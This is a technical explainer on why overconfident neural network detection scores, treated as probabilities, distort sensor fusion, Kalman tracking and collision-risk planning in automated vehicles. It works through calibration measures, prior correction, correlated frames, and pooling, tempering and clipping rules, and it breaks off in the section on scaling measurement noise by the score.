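# Overconfident neural network scores used as probabilities in sensor fusion and planning

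## How a network's score enters a fusion filter or a planner

Automated vehicles and mobile robots use neural networks to find nearby objects. For each object, the network outputs a position, a class such as pedestrian or car, and a score between 0 and 1 that should be high when the detection is right. Other software then merges the detections from several sensors, tracks each object and chooses a path. Much of that software is based on probability theory. Bayes' rule combines evidence from different sensors, the Kalman filter estimates an object's position and speed from noisy measurements, and some planners reject any motion whose computed probability of collision exceeds a limit.

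Fusion filters and planners take probabilities or error sizes as inputs. A network's score lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, and engineers often use it as one without checking that detections scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. If they are right only seven times in ten, the network is overconfident. A low score can also be overconfident, for example if one in ten cases scored 0.02 for "pedestrian" is a pedestrian. For a moving vehicle, this is probably the more dangerous error.

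### One pedestrian, from the sensors to the brakes

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the common architecture of an automated vehicle as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception is itself a chain of modules. According to the survey *To New Beginnings* (2025), modular systems typically use "tracking by detection", in which a detector finds the objects in each frame and a tracker links them over time.

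Suppose a woman steps off the kerb ahead of such a vehicle. One detector processes the camera image and another the point cloud from the LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The camera detector returns several overlapping boxes around her, each with a centre, a width, a height and a score. A routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the boxes that overlap it too much. Only the order of the scores matters here, so the routine would keep the same box whether the two best scores were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.4 and 0.3.

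Trackers then commonly ignore boxes that score below a threshold, so a small difference in score can decide whether a person is in the data at all. *BoostTrack++* (2024) shows a box with a score of 0.56, just below the standard threshold of 0.6 for MOT17, a tracking benchmark. *Adaptive Confidence Threshold for ByteTrack in Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) explains that ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, first matches high-scoring detections to the objects it is already following, then tries to match low-scoring ones to the remaining objects. A threshold doesn't require the scores to be probabilities, but it does require their scale to stay the same. If a retrained detector gives higher scores to everything, a threshold of 0.6 lets in more false alarms than before.

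In sensor fusion, a network's score acts as a weight on its sensor's evidence. Suppose the camera detector gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and the LiDAR detector gives it 0.6. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) uses a very similar case to explain why the quality of scores matters: if the detection network cannot confidently predict whether an obstruction is present, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. Bayesian fusion weights the evidence by adding log-odds, so inflated scores from a camera network can outweigh better evidence from a LiDAR network.

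Trackers differ in how they estimate whether a track corresponds to a real object. In *Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification* (2020), every track has a class probability and a separate probability that the object exists. Many other trackers have one confidence value per track, and *Minkowski Tracker* (2022) notes that the most common definition is the average of the detection scores. That average doesn't measure whether the detections belong together, so a track that jumps from one person to another can keep a confidence of 0.9 throughout. *Reliable Multi-Object Tracking in the Presence of Unreliable Detections* (2021) interprets the score as the probability that the object belongs to the desired class and combines it with the Kalman filter's probability for the box's position.

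The most explicit use of the score is in Küppers's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, which feeds it into a Bayes filter that estimates the probability that an object exists. At each frame, the filter divides the score by the detector's overall precision (the share of its detections that are correct), multiplies the result by the existence probability carried over from earlier frames, and normalizes. The tracker drops any object whose existence probability falls below a threshold. Because the filter carries this probability forward, a wrong score in one frame also affects the next.

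Once the woman has a track, the prediction module estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. Shah and colleagues compare two predictors with the same backbone. Trajectron++ uses only the past states of each road user, while HAICU also uses the class probabilities. HAICU can therefore predict different paths for a track that is 0.95 pedestrian and one that is 0.6 pedestrian and 0.4 cyclist, since cyclists move differently. Both predictors output a set of possible futures, each with a probability, a mean path and a covariance, a matrix describing how large the position errors are and how they vary together.

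*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the planner's inputs as these predicted trajectories, the vehicle's own location and map data. The list does not include the detection score. In the planner of Shah and colleagues, a constraint keeps the vehicle out of any position where the computed probability of avoiding a collision drops below a chosen level. The constraint uses the predicted means and covariances but has no term for the possibility that the other road user is a false detection, or that a real one scored below the detection threshold. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) criticizes existing frameworks for lacking a principled way to carry uncertainty from perception to planning. It proposes a pipeline that passes on intent probabilities, forecast covariances and localization error and turns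 them into collision probabilities. This prevents the loss of information between modules, but it also passes any error in an early probability through to the final risk figure uncorrected.

### Logits, softmax and what training rewards

The last layer of a classification network produces one unrestricted number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into scores:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

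The softmax scores are positive and sum to one. With logits of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for "other", the scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. For a yes-or-no question, the network has a single logit z, and the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Both formulas produce numbers that have the form of probabilities, but neither takes into account how often the network is right, so any connection between the scores and observed frequencies has to come from training.

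Training does push in that direction, up to a point. The usual objective is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the correct class. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the expected log loss reaches its minimum only when the scores equal the true conditional probabilities. But a network trains on a finite set of examples, and a large network can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly. After that, the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to make the logits bigger. Doubling the logits in the example to 8, 2 and 0 raises the score for pedestrian from 0.936 to 0.997 and cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003, without making the network any better at recognizing pedestrians. When the network misclassifies a new image, the same inflation gives the wrong class a score near 1.

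Guo and colleagues observed this while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, the log loss on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network gained accuracy, in their words, "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". They do not claim to have found the general cause of overconfidence, but the mechanism explains why a team that selects networks by accuracy could end up with inflated scores without noticing.

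Overconfident scores can still be good for ranking. Doubling the logits makes the scores more extreme but leaves the order of the classes unchanged, and with a sigmoid output it also leaves the order of all the boxes unchanged. Average precision, the standard benchmark measure for detectors, depends only on that order. A detector can therefore rank first on a benchmark even if its scores are far from the frequencies with which its detections are correct. *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Melotti, Premebida and colleagues, 2022) found that the softmax scores of networks for pedestrians, cars and cyclists were concentrated near 0 and 1, with high values for false positives as well, whereas the logits had a much smoother distribution.

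### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the score. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

If a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. This probability is defined over a population of images and labels, so calibration is a property of the network and the population together, not of a single prediction. A network calibrated on one city's traffic may not be calibrated on another's.

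Scores are continuous, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same one, and the definition cannot be checked directly from a finite sample. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal and overconfident ones fall below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes that into account:

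ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n the total, acc(m) the share that is correct and conf(m) the mean score. Take 1,000 invented detections in three bins:

| Scores in the bin | Detections | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/3 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
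| 2/3 to 1 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.10, but in the top bin the scores imply a 5% error rate and the actual rate is 20%. A component that acts only on high-scoring detections will therefore encounter four times as many errors as the scores imply. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

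A low ECE isn't enough either. If all 1,000 detections get the same score of 0.585, the overall share that is correct, the ECE is zero, but the scores no longer separate good detections from bad. Two older measures, the Brier score and the log loss, also reflect how well the scores separate them. With y = 1 for a correct detection and y = 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², and the log loss is the average of −y·ln p − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p). Lower is better for both. If every score in the table equals its bin's mean, the Brier score is 0.204, against 0.243 for the constant score, so the overconfident but informative detector does better on this measure.

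The Brier score and the log loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasting the true probability minimizes their expected value. As Küppers explains, each splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and the refinement part reflects how well the scores separate the cases. In the top bin, replacing 0.95 with 0.80 would lower the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16, a difference equal to the squared gap, 0.15². The log loss penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily. A wrong detection with a score of 0.95 has a log loss of 3.0 and one with a score of 0.999 has a log loss of 6.9, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.90 to 1.00.

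### Class, existence and position

All of this assumes an agreed definition of "correct", which is easy for a whole image with one label. For a detection, a downstream component may depend on whether the class is right, whether an object is there at all, or how accurate the position is. An emergency brake needs the object's existence and position but mostly doesn't need to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist, while a trajectory predictor like HAICU needs the class.

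A detector discards its background boxes, so nobody can count the true negatives, and ordinary accuracy is undefined. Küppers uses precision instead and counts a detection as correct if its class matches and its box overlaps a real object enough. He measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. In his tracking experiments, the IoU has to exceed 0.5. A calibrated score of 0.8 then means that 80% of the boxes with that score have the right class and an IoU above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, fewer boxes count as correct, so the same scores become overconfident.

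The class score alone is a poor guide to a box's position. In *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of only 0.217 between class score and IoU for boxes with an IoU above 0.5. A separate output trained to predict the IoU had a correlation of 0.617 with it. They also found that ordinary non-maximum suppression discarded more than half of the boxes with an IoU above 0.9, because a worse box nearby had a higher class score.

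Detector designers responded by combining the two quantities. *IoU-aware Single-stage Object Detector for Accurate Localization* (2019) and *Probabilistic Anchor Assignment with IoU Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) both multiply the class score by a predicted IoU. Other detectors, which *Being Aware of Localization Accuracy By Generating Predicted-IoU-Guided Quality Scores* (2023) reviews, train the class score towards a target that depends on the IoU. This is sensible for ranking boxes, but it makes the score harder to use for anything else. With plain multiplication, a half-hidden pedestrian with a class score of 0.9 and a predicted IoU of 0.7 gets 0.63, as does an object with a class score of 0.63 and a predicted IoU of 1. A fusion filter that treats both as "63% pedestrian" gives the first too low a class probability, and a reliability diagram for the combined score can't distinguish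 the two cases.

None of these numbers measures the size of the position error, which a Kalman filter requires. *UTrack* (2024) points out that even a calibrated detection score covers only the classification and gives the tracker no variance. Küppers attributes this gap to training. A standard detector learns its boxes by minimizing squared error, which amounts to assuming the same fixed variance for every box. An engineer who assumes a smaller measurement error for high-scoring boxes is therefore treating confidence in the class as confidence in the position. Küppers avoids this by using detectors that also predict a variance for each box coordinate. His tracker passes the score to the existence filter and the covariance to the Kalman filter. In his experiments, the class scores tended to be overconfident, while the position estimates were underconfident, with predicted errors that were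 too large.

### Why the parts can pass and the whole fail

Suppose the woman is half hidden behind a van, and the perception system gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02, although the true frequency in such scenes is 0.10. The prediction module correctly estimates that a pedestrian in that spot would step into the vehicle's path one time in five. The planner brakes when the risk exceeds 1%. It computes a risk of 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%, and does not brake, although the real risk is 2%.

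Every component here may have passed its tests. The detector ranks the woman above every empty patch of road, which is what average precision measures. The prediction is accurate and the planner's arithmetic is correct. The system fails because no test covered the assumption that the detector's score is the frequency of the event in the planner's calculation. Better tests of each module in isolation would not rule out this failure. The interface specification would have to state which event the score refers to, at what overlap, on what population of scenes, and with how much error.

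A wrong score does not always change the plan. If the vehicle is already stopping for a red light, 0.02 and 0.10 lead to the same action. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) builds on this observation with a method that samples plausible versions of the scene, computes the planning cost for each, and estimates how much resolving the uncertainty would improve the plan. By that standard, many wrong scores are harmless. Shah and colleagues (2026) suspected that planners that use predicted uncertainty are sensitive to miscalibration, but they knew of no study that had measured how sensitive.

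## What Bayesian fusion assumes about a class score

A perception system usually classifies an object from several readings. The camera and LiDAR networks each produce a score, then another a tenth of a second later. Bayes' rule incorporates each reading by multiplying in its likelihood, which is the probability of the sensor data given a state of the world. A classification network outputs, at best, a posterior, which is the probability of the state given the data. Fusion goes wrong when engineers use the posterior as if it were the likelihood, or when they count the same evidence several times.

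### The log-odds update

Let O stand for "a pedestrian is here" and z_1 … z_t for the readings up to time t. Bayes' rule gives one equation for O and one for its opposite, and both have the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes it:

P(O | z_1…z_t) / P(not O | z_1…z_t) = [P(z_t | O, z_1…z_(t−1)) / P(z_t | not O, z_1…z_(t−1))] × [P(O | z_1…z_(t−1)) / P(not O | z_1…z_(t−1))]

This is exact, but the first factor on the right still contains every earlier reading. Fusion filters usually drop them by assuming conditional independence: given the true state, the earlier readings carry no further information about the new one. With L for the log-odds of O, the update becomes an addition:

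L_t = L_(t−1) + log [P(z_t | O) / P(z_t | not O)]

Mobile robots have long used this formula for occupancy grids, maps that divide space into cells and store the probability that each one contains an obstacle. *OHM* (2022) writes the grid update in this form. A laser return from inside a cell is more probable if the cell is occupied, so it adds to the cell's log-odds, while a beam that passes through the cell subtracts from them.

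For a camera, nobody can write down P(z_t | O), the probability of a particular image given a pedestrian. Engineers have the network's score s instead. If the score is a correct posterior on a population in which a share π of the cases are pedestrians, then applying Bayes' rule to the single reading gives

P(z | O) / P(z | not O) = [s / (1 − s)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Write ℓ(p) for log(p / (1 − p)). The update is then

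L_t = L_(t−1) + ℓ(s_t) − ℓ(π)

With a sigmoid output, ℓ(s_t) is the network's logit. Roboticists call P(O | z) an inverse sensor model because it is used to infer the state of the world from a reading. Collins, Collins and Ryan (2007), in *Improved Occupancy Grid Learning*, contrast it with forward models, which are used to predict readings from the state of the world. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) calls the assumption that makes the inverse model possible "the main incorrect assumption" of the method. One reason to doubt it is that a laser reading depends on every cell along the beam, so successive readings are not independent even when the state of one cell is known.

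The term ℓ(π) is easy to overlook. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013), an open-source mapping library, sets the prior to 0.5, which makes ℓ(π) zero, so the program only has to add up the log-odds of the readings. This convention is reasonable for a hand-made laser model that starts from "unknown". But if a programmer replaces the laser model with a neural network and changes nothing else, the program treats the scores as though half of the network's training cases had been positive.

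The same formula combines sensors at a single moment. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) derives it for detectors for ordinary and thermal camera images. For M sensors, the formula multiplies the M posteriors, divides by the prior raised to the power M − 1, and normalizes. With equal priors, scores of 0.80 and 0.70 for the same person fuse to 0.90, because 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) = 0.90. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 fuse to 0.5, whereas non-maximum suppression would keep the 0.95.

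### Dividing out the training prior

Speech recognition researchers had encountered the prior problem by 1990. Recognizers of that period used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states that produce the audible signal. The model requires a likelihood, the probability of each short slice of sound given a phoneme. Morgan and Bourlard (1990), in *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Multilayer Perceptrons with Hidden Markov Models*, trained a network to classify slices of German speech into 50 phonemes and at first passed its outputs directly to the model. The network classified single slices well, but the recognizer did badly on words. When Morgan and Bourlard divided each output by the phoneme's frequency in the training data, classification of single slices got slightly worse but word recognition improved, sometimes by 10 to 20%.

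Morgan and Bourlard attributed the original failure at least partly to a mismatch between the phoneme frequencies in the training and test sentences. *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (Renals, Morgan and colleagues, 1994) built on the same statistical interpretation of network outputs, and the corrected quantity became known as a scaled likelihood. *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (2020) defines it as the posterior divided by a separately estimated prior. The scaled likelihood differs from the true likelihood by a factor that is the same for all classes, so the factor cancels when the filter normalizes.

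Suppose a team trains a pedestrian classifier for a vehicle on image crops, half of which show pedestrians, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on that mix. Among crops that score 0.9, there are nine pedestrian crops for every background crop. On the road, only 5% of crops show a pedestrian, so there are nineteen background crops for every pedestrian crop, compared with one in training. Among road crops that score 0.9, there are therefore nine pedestrian crops for every nineteen background crops, and the correct probability is 9/28, or about 0.32.

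This calculation assumes that only the proportions of pedestrians and backgrounds have changed, and that each class looks as it did in training. It also requires knowing the 5% prevalence in use, which must be estimated separately.

The error can also make the fused probability too low. Suppose the team trains the classifier on data with the same class mix as the road, including 5% pedestrians, and it is perfectly calibrated on that mix. A half-hidden person gets a score of 0.3. That score raises the probability of a pedestrian from 0.05 to 0.3, which multiplies the odds by about 8. Two conditionally independent readings of 0.3 should bring the probability to 0.78. A filter with its prior fixed at 0.5 treats each reading as evidence against a pedestrian and arrives at 0.16. For rare and vulnerable road users, this seems the worse of the two mistakes, and no reliability diagram of the classifier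 would reveal it.

The camera score of 0.9 and the LiDAR score of 0.6 from the previous section show how much depends on the two priors. If the scores are calibrated on the training mix and the readings are conditionally independent, the same pair of numbers can mean any of the following:

| Pedestrian share in training | Pedestrian share in use | Correct fused probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0.93 |
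| 50% | 5% | 0.42 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.996 |

Chen and colleagues point out that summing logits without dividing out the class prior over-counts the prior, and that the over-counting grows with the number of sensors. But they assumed equal priors by default, because these worked better in their tests than priors computed from class frequencies. Their performance measures depend only on how the detections rank, so this result is weak evidence about whether a fused score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. To compute the class frequencies, they counted the annotated people, bicycles and cars, but they had no way to count background, so they gave it a dummy number and varied it.

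For a detector, the prior depends on which boxes are counted. Real objects are very rare among all the candidate boxes in an image. Among the boxes the detector outputs, the share that are correct is its precision, and Küppers's existence filter divides each score by this precision. If 70% of a detector's output boxes are correct, a score of 0.7 equals the precision and leaves the odds in such a filter unchanged.

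Another option is to estimate the likelihoods directly. In *Probabilistic Object Classification using CNN ML-MAP layers*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2020) removed the softmax from a network trained to classify pedestrians, cars and cyclists. They built histograms of the network's logits for each class on the training set and used these as class-conditional likelihoods, with equal priors. On camera images of objects from untrained classes, such as trams and tree trunks, the mean top score fell from 0.983 with softmax to 0.708 with this method. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 95.9% to 94.9% on the known classes.

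A lower score for a tram is an improvement, since the ideal would be one third for each class. But Melotti and colleagues also treat scores near 0 and 1 as signs of overconfidence in their own right, even though a classifier that is nearly always right should produce many such scores. Another weakness of using the histograms as likelihoods is that they come from the training set, where a network's logits are usually more favourable than on new images.

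### Five frames at 0.9

Suppose a camera detector gives a roadside object a score of 0.9 in five successive frames. The prior is 0.5 in training and in use. Detections with this score are right only 70% of the time.

| Case | Odds for a pedestrian | Probability | Chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fusion takes 0.9 from each frame | 9⁵ = 59,049 to 1 | 0.99998 | 1 in 59,050 |
| Correct score of 0.7, conditionally independent frames | (7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1 | 0.986 | 1 in 70 |
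| Correct score of 0.7, all frames repeat the same error | 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 3 in 10 |

A detector tends to repeat an error from frame to frame while the cause stays in view. If it mistakes a woman on a bus shelter poster for a real person, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. By then the filter has five readings that amount to one piece of evidence. Detectors that use different sensors can also make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues show statues that both their ordinary and thermal detectors marked as pedestrians. One of the scores was low, so fusion reduced the combined score, but two high scores would have increased it.

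The same thing happens in occupancy grids with sensors that don't use a neural network. A laser beam passes through a glass wall on every scan, and each scan adds to the evidence that the way is clear. *Learning Sensor Models for Evidence Grids*, a project page from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that hand-made sonar models were "totally ineffective" in surroundings with many mirror-like surfaces. The team had first used them in a cluttered laboratory that turned out to be unusually benign.

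Three faults can produce an overconfident fused probability, and each affects a different part of the formula L_t = L_(t−1) + ℓ(s_t) − ℓ(π). A wrong prior is an error in ℓ(π), which adds the same offset at every update, with a sign that depends on the direction of the error. An inflated score is an error in ℓ(s_t), such as 2.20 in place of 0.85 when a score of 0.9 should be 0.7. Dependence between frames or sensors makes the addition invalid, even if every term is correct.

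Calibrating each frame corrects only the inflated score. In the example, it replaces 0.9 with 0.7 and reduces the fused result from 0.99998 to 0.986, which is correct if the frames are conditionally independent. If they all repeat one error, the fused result still implies a 1 in 70 chance of error, when the real chance is 3 in 10, about 21 times as high. Calibration also does not fix the error from the prior. The classifier with scores of 0.3 was calibrated on the road's own mix, and the filter still went wrong because it left out ℓ(π).

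A team can tell the faults apart by checking different outputs. Plotting single-frame scores against observed frequencies will show whether the scores are inflated. Repeating the plot on data with the class prevalence found in deployment will show whether the training prior still fits. Dependence between frames shows up only in the fused probabilities, which are best grouped by the number of frames used. If these probabilities are calibrated for objects seen in one frame but badly overconfident for objects seen in twenty, the single-frame score is unlikely to be the cause.

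### Averaging and tempering

The simplest protection against repeated evidence is to average the probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling. Five frames at 0.7 average to 0.7, which is correct if they all repeat one error but much too low if they are conditionally independent, in which case the correct value is 0.986. Averaging can also rank an object that two sensors detected below one that a sensor missed. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one person has scores of 0.80 and 0.70 from two cameras, which average to 0.75, while another keeps a single score of 0.85 because the thermal detector missed him. On their pedestrian benchmark, averaging did worse than keeping the higher score.

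Log-linear pooling is a weighted sum of log-odds:

L = ℓ(π) + Σ w_i · [ℓ(s_i) − ℓ(π)]

When every weight is 1, this is Bayes' rule under conditional independence. When the weights sum to 1, it averages the log-odds, so five frames at 0.7 give 0.7, as they do in linear pooling. Chen and colleagues note that weights learned jointly for two sensors can reduce the influence of sensors whose signals are correlated, but learning them requires recordings of the same scenes from both sensors.

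Tempering uses a single weight w below 1 for every update. Speech recognition has long relied on it because neighbouring slices of sound are very similar. Morgan and Bourlard had to increase the penalty for starting a new word when the network's input covered a longer stretch of sound. They showed that this was equivalent to scaling down the log probabilities by a number reflecting the dependence between neighbouring slices, and they chose that number by trial on about 50 sentences. *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) likewise says that modelling the correlation properly would be very hard, and that scaling down the log likelihood is a remedy. According to *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010), all practical recognizers use a scale factor, in this case on the language model's log probabilities. When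 picking the best sentence, giving the language model more weight has the same effect as giving the sound less.

How far to temper depends on the correlation and on the number of frames. One case has an exact answer. If the evidence in each of n frames is Gaussian with the same variance, and every pair of frames has correlation ρ given the true state, the correct weight is

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

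With ρ = 0.5 and five frames, w is 1/3, and five calibrated scores of 0.7 give 0.80. As n grows, the total evidence approaches that of 1/ρ independent frames, here two, so further scores of 0.7 never raise the probability above about 0.84. If the weight stays fixed at 1/3, the probability keeps rising and reaches 0.9998 after 30 frames, when the correct value is still about 0.84. A constant weight therefore only slows the growth of overconfidence, and over a long track the filter can end up almost as overconfident as it would with no weight.

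Tempering is also easy to confuse with temperature scaling, a recalibration method that divides a network's logits by a fitted constant T. With a prior of 0.5, the two have the same effect on the update, but they correct different faults. A T fitted on single frames corrects inflated scores; for example, a T of 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.7. A T fitted on fused tracks corrects inflation and dependence together, and will be wrong for tracks of a different length. Neither can correct the prior, which requires shifting the logits by a constant. When Chen and colleagues included a detector from another group in their fusion, they needed both a temperature and a shift for its logits. They suspected differences in training, which could include a different prior.

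*Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (2020) considers a network that predicts the state of each grid cell from the last several measurements together, instead of adding up the frames. Such a network can learn from its training data how much weight to give a repeated reading. But writing its predictions directly into the map loses the smoothing effect of a filter and lets in outliers, so the paper returns to an iterative update.

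### Clipping

Clipping limits the summed log-odds without changing how readings are added. Hornung and colleagues add 0.85 to a cell's log-odds for a laser hit (a probability of 0.7) and subtract 0.4 for a beam that passes through. They keep the total between −2 and 3.5 (probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97). An unknown cell reaches either limit after five agreeing readings, and more readings of the same kind don't change its value.

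Hornung and colleagues set the limits mainly to let the map adapt. Without limits, a cell observed as free a hundred times needs about a hundred contrary readings before it counts as occupied, assuming hits and misses have equal weight. With the limits and weights they chose, three hits are enough to turn a cell from "certainly free" to "occupied", and nine misses to turn it back. They chose these values by experiment, for laser mapping in mostly static surroundings.

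The upper limit gives 0.97 for the five camera frames, whether the scores are 0.9 or 0.7. If the frames repeat one error, 0.97 is far closer to the truth than 0.99998, but it still implies a 3% error when the real error is 30%. The limit holds for a track of any length and doesn't require estimating a correlation.

Clipping prevents the map from representing small probabilities. With a lower limit of 0.12, no cell can have an occupancy probability of 1%, even if the robot has driven through it repeatedly. A planner with a risk limit of 1% cannot use these numbers as probabilities, because every cell would exceed that limit. Widening the clipping limits allows smaller probabilities but also allows more overconfidence.

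### Evidential rules

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory, lets a source leave part of its belief unassigned. A camera at night might assign a mass of 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.1 to "no pedestrian", and leave 0.4 unassigned. An ordinary probability would have to divide that 0.4 between the two. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the products of contradictory pairs, and normalizing the rest.

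*Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Fusion for Multi-Modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a preprint without peer review, works through one detection. The LiDAR detector assigns 0.818 to the leading class and leaves 0.181 unassigned to any class, while the camera detector assigns 0.879 and leaves 0.120 unassigned. Fusion raises the belief in the leading class to 0.978 and leaves 0.022 unassigned. Because the two detectors hardly disagree, the unassigned mass after fusion is approximately the product of their two unassigned masses.

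This product assumes that the sources are independent, as the Bayesian sum does. Suppose each of the five camera frames puts 0.7 on "pedestrian" and leaves 0.3 open. Dempster's rule then gives 0.998, which is higher than Bayes' rule gives for five scores of 0.7. If no mass is open, Dempster's rule and the Bayesian product with equal priors give the same result. The preprint presents lower uncertainty after fusion as an advantage of its method, but the stated uncertainty would fall in the same way if the second detector were a copy of the first.

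A probability of 0.5 can mean either that the sensors see nothing useful or that they contradict each other. An evidential rule separates these two situations, so a vehicle might slow down and look again in the first and suspect a faulty sensor in the second. However, the masses are not frequencies. In the preprint's example, someone has to decide whether to give the planner the LiDAR detector's belief of 0.818, or 0.879, which includes an equal share of the open mass, and then check the chosen number against observed frequencies like any other score. Changing the rule can still help when sensors are unreliable. *Constructing dependable certainty grids from unreliable sensor data* (2008) found that two alternative algorithms outperformed the usual Bayesian grid update in simulation and on a mobile robot.

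For the five frames, the correct fused probability is 0.986 if they are conditionally independent and 0.70 if they all repeat the same error.

| Rule | Five raw scores of 0.9 | Five calibrated scores of 0.7 | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian sum, full weight | 0.99998 | 0.986 | Protection against repeated errors |
| Linear pooling | 0.90 | 0.70 | Gains from agreement between independent readings |
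| Tempering with w = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.89 | Accuracy at other track lengths and correlations |
| Clipping at log-odds of 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Probabilities outside the limits |
| Dempster's rule, remainder unassigned | 0.99999 | 0.998 | A direct reading as a frequency |

No rule based only on the five scores can get both cases right, because the scores are the same in both. Getting both right also requires knowing how the errors depend on each other, and only recorded sequences with known outcomes can supply that information.

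### When order or a bound is enough

Some uses of a score don't require a probability. A speech recognizer that only has to output the best sentence can multiply all its log scores by any positive constant without changing the result. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* notes that the scale becomes crucial once the recognizer computes posterior probabilities for individual words, because an overly peaked distribution puts all its weight on the leading hypothesis. Ranking detections doesn't require a probability either. Chen and colleagues observe that with two detectors it is enough to rescale one to match the other. The fused ranking will then be just as good even if both are overconfident by the same factor.

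Hornung and colleagues write that a map of free and occupied cells is sufficient for many robot navigation tasks, including obstacle avoidance. When hits and misses have equal weight, their log-odds update is equivalent to counting hits and misses, so assigning each hit a probability of 0.7 or 0.9 makes no difference to whether a cell counts as occupied.

A tracker can do something similar by confirming an object once the detector has found it in, say, three of the last five frames. The team can measure on recorded sequences how often this rule confirms a false object or misses a real one. The measured rates already include the effect of dependence between frames, at least for conditions like those in the recordings. The rule delays confirmation. At ten frames per second, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres between the first detection and the third. The rule also gives the planner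 either a confirmed object or nothing, so a planner that multiplies the probability of a pedestrian by the probability of a collision has to get the pedestrian probability from another source.

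## What Kalman filters and risk limits assume about uncertainty

Once a tracker has confirmed a pedestrian, it estimates her position and speed, and the planner decides how close the vehicle may pass. Most trackers estimate the position with a Kalman filter. The filter needs the size of the detector's position error, not a class probability, and it gives the planner an error size for its own estimate. Several trackers nevertheless compute the detector's error size from the detection score. A planner that relies on the result can miscalculate the collision risk by several orders of magnitude.

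### The Kalman update

The filter keeps an estimate x of the position and a variance P for the error in that estimate. Between frames, a motion model moves the estimate forward and increases P by the process noise Q, because the pedestrian may have changed speed. When a detection arrives at position z with error variance R, the filter updates as follows (here in one dimension):

K = P / (P + R)

x_new = x + K · (z − x)

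P_new = (1 − K) · P

The gain, K, is the weight on the new detection. If P and R are equal, K is 0.5 and the new estimate lies halfway between the prediction and the detection. A smaller R moves the estimate closer to the detection. With several dimensions, P and R become covariance matrices, but the update works the same way.

P_new is the real error variance only if R is the real variance of the detector's error, that error averages zero, and it is independent of the error in the prediction. The filter calculates P_new from P and R but not from the detection z, so P_new is the same however far z lands from the prediction. This calculation therefore can't reveal that R is wrong.

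The gain depends only on the ratio of P to R. If an engineer divides P, Q and R by 100, every position estimate stays the same, but every reported variance becomes 100 times smaller. Tuning a filter for accurate positions therefore doesn't ensure that its variances match its actual errors. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) reports severe overconfidence in standard trackers for automated driving.

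R can be measured directly. Osterburg and colleagues match a detector's output to annotated objects and compute the covariance of the differences for each class. They can also express this covariance along and across the object instead of in map coordinates, since the errors in the two directions differ. Other trackers use a fixed rule. *FusionSORT* (Baisa, 2025), like earlier trackers, sets the standard deviation of a box's position to 5% of the box's predicted width or height, which is 5 pixels for a box 100 pixels wide.

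### Scaling R by the score

Du, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *GIAOTracker*, a tracker for drone videos, objected that a fixed R treats good and bad detections alike. They replaced it with

R_scaled = (1 − score) · R

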